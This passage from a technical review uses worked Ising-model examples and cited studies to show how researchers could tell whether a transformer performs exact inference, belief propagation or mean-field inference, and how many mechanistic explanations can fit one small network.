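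Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the mechanism is "an implementation of genuine Bayesian inference for the task". The interventions support this well for the step from the belief to the two predictions. The account of how attention and the layer norm combine the evidence depends more on measurements of the intact network, although it correctly predicts that an added belief has a larger effect after two tokens. The task also requires little of an inference algorithm. Each context has only five possible posteriors, and the cause is hidden only until its token appears, so training regularly shows the network the correct answer. By contrast, no word in the text identifies the head of "with".

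The networks also could not have learned that the middle variable causes the other two, because the same probabilities would arise if one of those two caused the middle variable, which then caused the other. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit, which applies to any learner that sees only such data. A network can therefore give the right posterior for the middle variable, and respond correctly when researchers change it, without representing the direction of causation.

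## Telling one inference algorithm from another

Interventions can show that a network uses a belief, but they often leave open how the network computed it. A posterior over dependency heads could come from mean-field inference, belief propagation, or a shortcut that happens to work on the training data. These methods often give the same answer, so researchers need cases where their answers differ.

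### A case with two variables

In "Maria watched the man with binoculars", let $s_1$ be +1 if the head of "with" is "watched" and −1 if it is "man". Let $s_2$ be +1 if "with" means "using" and −1 if it means "carrying". The two variables tend to agree, and the context slightly favours "watched":

$$p(s_1, s_2) \propto \exp(J s_1 s_2 + h s_1), \qquad J = 1, \quad h = 0.5$$

$J$ is the *coupling* between the variables. The *field* $h$ is outside evidence about $s_1$ alone. The four combinations have these weights:

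| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | $e^{1.5} = 4.482$ |
| +1 | −1 | $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ |
| −1 | +1 | $e^{-1.5} = 0.223$ |
| −1 | −1 | $e^{0.5} = 1.649$ |

The mean of a variable is its probability of being +1 minus its probability of being −1. Dividing by the total weight, 6.960, gives exact means of 0.462 for $s_1$ and 0.352 for $s_2$. In general, the means are $\tanh(h)$ and $\tanh(J)\tanh(h)$. The coupling does not affect the mean of $s_1$ because $s_2$ has no evidence of its own.

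Belief propagation computes both means correctly. The message from $s_2$ to $s_1$ excludes whatever $s_1$ sent, and $s_2$ has no other input, so the mean of $s_1$ stays at $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$. The message from $s_1$ to $s_2$ gives $s_2$ a mean of $0.762 \times 0.462 = 0.352$.

In mean-field inference, each variable responds to the other's current mean:

$$m_1 = \tanh(0.5 + m_2), \qquad m_2 = \tanh(m_1)$$

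If both means start at zero and $m_1$ is updated before $m_2$, the first round gives $m_1 = 0.462$, which is exactly right, and $m_2 = 0.432$. The second round counts $m_2$ as new evidence about $s_1$, although it came entirely from $s_1$, and the means rise to 0.731 and 0.624. They settle at 0.827 and 0.679, which makes the probability of "watched" 0.914 instead of the exact 0.731.

This echo grows as the coupling increases. With couplings of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, mean-field inference gives $s_1$ a mean of 0.486, 0.563, 0.827 and 0.984, while the correct value is always 0.462. If the coupling is above 1, mean-field inference can give confident estimates without any evidence. With $J = 2$ and $h = 0$, both exact means are zero, but the mean-field equations also have solutions with both means near 0.96 or both near −0.96. *Sampling Decisions* (2025), which uses the same equations for larger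 networks of variables, notes that strongly polarised solutions of this kind make mean-field estimates overconfident.

### Adding a loop

Belief propagation is exact on trees, so it gives the same answer as exact inference for two variables, but the answers can differ for three variables in a triangle. The table gives the mean of $s_1$ when only $s_1$ has a field, which is again 0.5.

| Graph | Exact | Belief propagation | Mean-field |
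|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, coupling 1 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.827 |
| Triangle, all couplings 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.536 | 0.803 |
| Triangle, coupling between $s_2$ and $s_3$ changed to −0.5 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.604 |

In the triangle, belief propagation still prevents evidence from going straight back to its sender, but evidence from $s_1$ can return to it through $s_2$ and then $s_3$. If one coupling is negative, this evidence returns with the opposite sign and makes belief propagation underconfident. But mean-field inference remains overconfident, because the evidence that both neighbours send straight back outweighs the evidence that goes around the loop.

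Couplings and fields of this size are not unusual. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) tests its algorithm with couplings of 1 and fields between −0.5 and 0.5. *Belief Optimization for Binary Networks* (2013) notes that when belief propagation fails to converge on a graph with loops, it can get stuck in a repeating cycle of beliefs.

### What to look for in a transformer

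Researchers could train a transformer on many small graphs of this kind, with the couplings and fields as input and variable values sampled from the true distribution as targets. Only the exact posterior would achieve the lowest possible loss, and any remaining errors could indicate which algorithm the network uses.

If attention uses mean-field inference, its overconfidence should grow with the coupling, even on graphs without loops. Overconfidence alone would not be enough to identify mean-field inference, because exact inference with wrong parameters can also cause it. *Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model* (2026) describes an extreme case in which posterior samples agree with one another but carry no information about the truth. In the two-variable example, exact inference that assumed a field of 1.18 and a coupling of 1.16 would give the same means as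 mean-field inference. Changing the real coupling would distinguish the two explanations. As the coupling approaches zero, the mean-field answer for $s_1$ falls to 0.462, while exact inference with a field of 1.18 gives 0.827 at every coupling.

Researchers could also test the messages directly by raising the field on $s_1$ from 0.5 to 1. The message that $s_1$ receives from $s_2$ should stay neutral under belief propagation but rise from 0.679 to 0.735 under mean-field inference. Since attention sends the same value vector to every recipient, a transformer would need another way to remove the echo, such as a feed-forward layer that subtracts the recipient's own contribution. Without one, it would make echo errors even on trees, as the update in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* does.

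This test works best on models in which every position can attend to the whole input. In a left-to-right model, an echo could arise only if the model stored its probability estimates for both variables at the same later position.

The algorithms also differ in how their answers change from round to round. On a tree, belief propagation finishes once messages have crossed the longest path, whereas in the example mean-field inference reaches the right answer for $s_1$ and then moves away from it. Probing successive layers could test for this drift. A network that learned a shortcut might show neither pattern. For example, it could ignore the coupling and answer $\tanh(h)$ for $s_1$, which is correct for every graph in the table. Giving $s_2$ a field of 0.5 as well would reveal this shortcut, because with a coupling of 1 the exact mean of $s_1$ rises to 0.700 while the shortcut still gives 0.462.

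Training makes these signs harder to find, because a network limited to mean-field updates can adjust its parameters to compensate. With an internal coupling of about 0.80 and an internal field of about 0.22, the mean-field equations give both means correctly in the two-variable example. But this adjustment is right for only one field strength. If the network scaled every field down by the same proportion, it would give $s_1$ a mean of 0.118 instead of 0.100 for a field of 0.1, and 0.683 instead of 0.762 for a field of 1. The test graphs should therefore include couplings and fields outside the training range.

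### Why mistakes are better evidence than correct answers

An algorithm's characteristic errors identify it much better than its correct answers do, just as identical wrong answers are better evidence that one student copied from another. If exact inference, belief propagation and a good shortcut all predict 0.462, observing 0.462 leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. An answer of 0.393 on the triangle with a negative coupling would strongly favour belief propagation. Training also penalises such errors, so a network that makes them where the algorithm would is unlikely to have learned them from the data. The additive approximation in the Mess3 networks was informative for the same reason.

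But some mistakes reveal the network's assumptions about the data rather than its algorithm. The transformers of Garnier-Brun and colleagues made the same mistakes as belief propagation with the wrong grammar, but any exact method using that grammar would have made them too. However, the transformers closely matched the exact answers on ordinary test data, which is evidence against mean-field inference with the true parameters, because that method would have made echo errors.

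Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Their transformers had 12 layers and learned to fit a linear relationship with 20 input variables from up to 40 examples in the prompt. One hypothesis was that each layer performs a step of *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves an estimate in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The other was that the transformers use an iterative version of *Newton's method*, which also takes into account how the error surface curves and needs far fewer steps.

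Fu and colleagues trained a new output layer for each layer of the network to see what the network would have predicted at that point. For each prompt, they measured how similar these prediction errors were to those of Newton's method and gradient descent after each number of steps. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more steps of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match these layers grew exponentially with depth.

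Fu and colleagues then used data that are difficult for gradient descent because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 steps of Newton's method. But BFGS, a related algorithm that estimates the curvature indirectly, also matched the transformer's layers well, so they claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this type. They also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitated Newton's method.

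The same comparison would work for inference if researchers measured errors from the exact posterior instead of the outcome. The examples in the main regression task contained no noise, but in a probabilistic task every algorithm misses the random part of the outcome, which would make all their errors look alike. For each graph, researchers could subtract the exact posterior from the network's belief after every layer and compare the result with the errors of mean-field inference and belief propagation after every round.

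### Recovering the rule from recorded activity

Matching errors requires a list of candidate algorithms. *Inferring Inference* (Raju, Li and colleagues, 2023; revised October 2026) instead tries to recover the algorithm from brain recordings. It assumes that the brain holds beliefs about a set of variables and updates those beliefs by passing messages along a graph. The method looks for the variables, the couplings between them and a single *message function*, which calculates each message from the sender's belief, the recipient's belief and the coupling. Mean-field inference and belief propagation correspond to different message functions.

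They tested the method on a simulated brain, a recurrent network with 500 recorded neurons. They had trained it to run an inference algorithm on ten binary variables, with each belief spread across many neurons. The algorithm was a version of the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations, which add a correction for the echo to mean-field inference. If $x_i$ is the probability that variable $i$ is +1, the message from $j$ to $i$ is

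$$2J_{ij}x_j + 4J_{ij}^2(1-2x_i)\,x_j(1-x_j)$$

The first term is an ordinary mean-field message. The second depends on the recipient's own belief and lowers the message when $x_i$ is above one half. As printed, this term is twice as large as in the standard TAP equations, but that doesn't affect the test, since the aim is to recover whatever rule the network was trained on. *Deep Implicit Attention*, a blog post that interprets attention through mean-field theory, calls the corresponding term in its equations a self-correction.

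The TAP correction also produces a recognizable error. In the two-variable example, the standard TAP equations give means of 0.337 and 0.178, which are too low because TAP is meant for variables with many weak links and overcorrects when there is a single strong link.

Raju and colleagues fitted the model to the neural activity and the inputs. They tried different numbers of variables, and the correct number, ten, gave the best predictions on new data. The method also recovered the beliefs and how the neurons encoded them. The model fitted the recordings very well, but its couplings and message function at first differed from the true ones. After they removed unnecessary terms from the message function, both closely matched the true ones.

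### What the recordings can and cannot determine

The method depends on all links sharing the same message function, so the same few parameters must describe every link. If each link could have its own function, a researcher could fit the recordings with the wrong graph by making the functions complicated enough, though Raju and colleagues expect such a fit to fail on new data.

Even then, the strength of the couplings remains ambiguous. Suppose the message has the form

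$$g_1 J_{ij} x_j + g_2 J_{ij}^2 (1-2x_i)\,x_j(1-x_j)$$

Doubling every coupling, halving $g_1$ and dividing $g_2$ by four leaves all the messages unchanged. It also leaves $g_2/g_1^2$ unchanged, and this ratio is 0 for mean-field inference and 1 for the rule in the simulation. Because of this rescaling, we can't infer the strength of the couplings from the messages, but we can still tell whether the messages correct for the echo. Raju and colleagues found several other combined changes to the couplings and the message function that had little effect on the fit. Preferring the simplest message function removed most of this ambiguity.

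They also replaced parts of the model with general-purpose neural networks. The most flexible version had no graph or messages, yet it also fitted the activity well when given plenty of data. The models with messages did clearly better only when the data were limited to 100 short recordings. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that a network passes messages.

Very strong inputs mask the interactions between variables, while weak ones may not reveal the nonlinear effects that distinguish one algorithm from another. In the two-variable example, a field of 3 gives $s_1$ a mean above 0.99 under both mean-field and exact inference. Raju and colleagues got the best results from inputs with a wide range of strengths.

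Their test favoured the method. The simulated brain did pass messages, and in the main analysis they assumed the correct form for everything except the message function, whose possible forms included the true one. They call their restriction to simple binary models their strongest and "arguably worst" assumption. They have not yet applied the method to a real brain, but they suggest that experiments could look for predictable errors such as counting evidence twice.

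### Applying the method to transformers

Nobody seems to have applied this method to a transformer. In some ways it would be easier than in a brain, because researchers can record every activation without noise and run as many inputs as they like. The main obstacle is that the simulated brain used the same rule at every time step, whereas a transformer's layers usually have different weights. Wu and Tu's model would be a good first test, since it repeats the same update in every round and its algorithm is known.

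For ordinary transformers, researchers could fit a separate message function for each layer. A layer applies the same matrices at every position, so all the variables in the graph could still share that layer's function if each had its own position. But a transformer can keep several variables at one position, and its feed-forward layers could then process each one differently. Different layers might also do different jobs, such as retrieving the couplings before inference begins.

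Unlimited data would not settle the matter, because a flexible model without messages would then fit just as well. A more demanding test would fit the message function on some graphs and use it to predict the network's activations on graphs with new shapes and couplings. Researchers would also have to intervene on the beliefs the method found, but even success there would not be conclusive, because Sutter and colleagues showed that parasite features can pass intervention tests.

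### How many explanations fit one network

*Inferring Inference* makes simplifying assumptions partly because many explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both methods always give the same result through different intermediate steps.

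The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They then started instead with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded correctly to interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

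As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had only one explanation when the search started with circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one when it started with algorithms.

The problem is probably smaller for probabilistic inference than these numbers suggest. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and its output is either 0 or 1, so few tests could rule out an explanation. A network that gives graded probabilities for many graphs is much harder to match by accident. In line with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, although it did not fall significantly further beyond four. Testing one proposed algorithm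 on several predictions and many kinds of graph should also help.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably may be good enough. They compare this with classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Whether it matters which inference algorithm the network uses depends on which algorithms are being compared. No test of the final answers could distinguish the usual form of belief propagation from the shorter calculation that Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed, and the difference would not matter for predicting the network's behaviour. The difference between belief propagation and mean-field inference does matter, because it affects how confident the network is in its answers.
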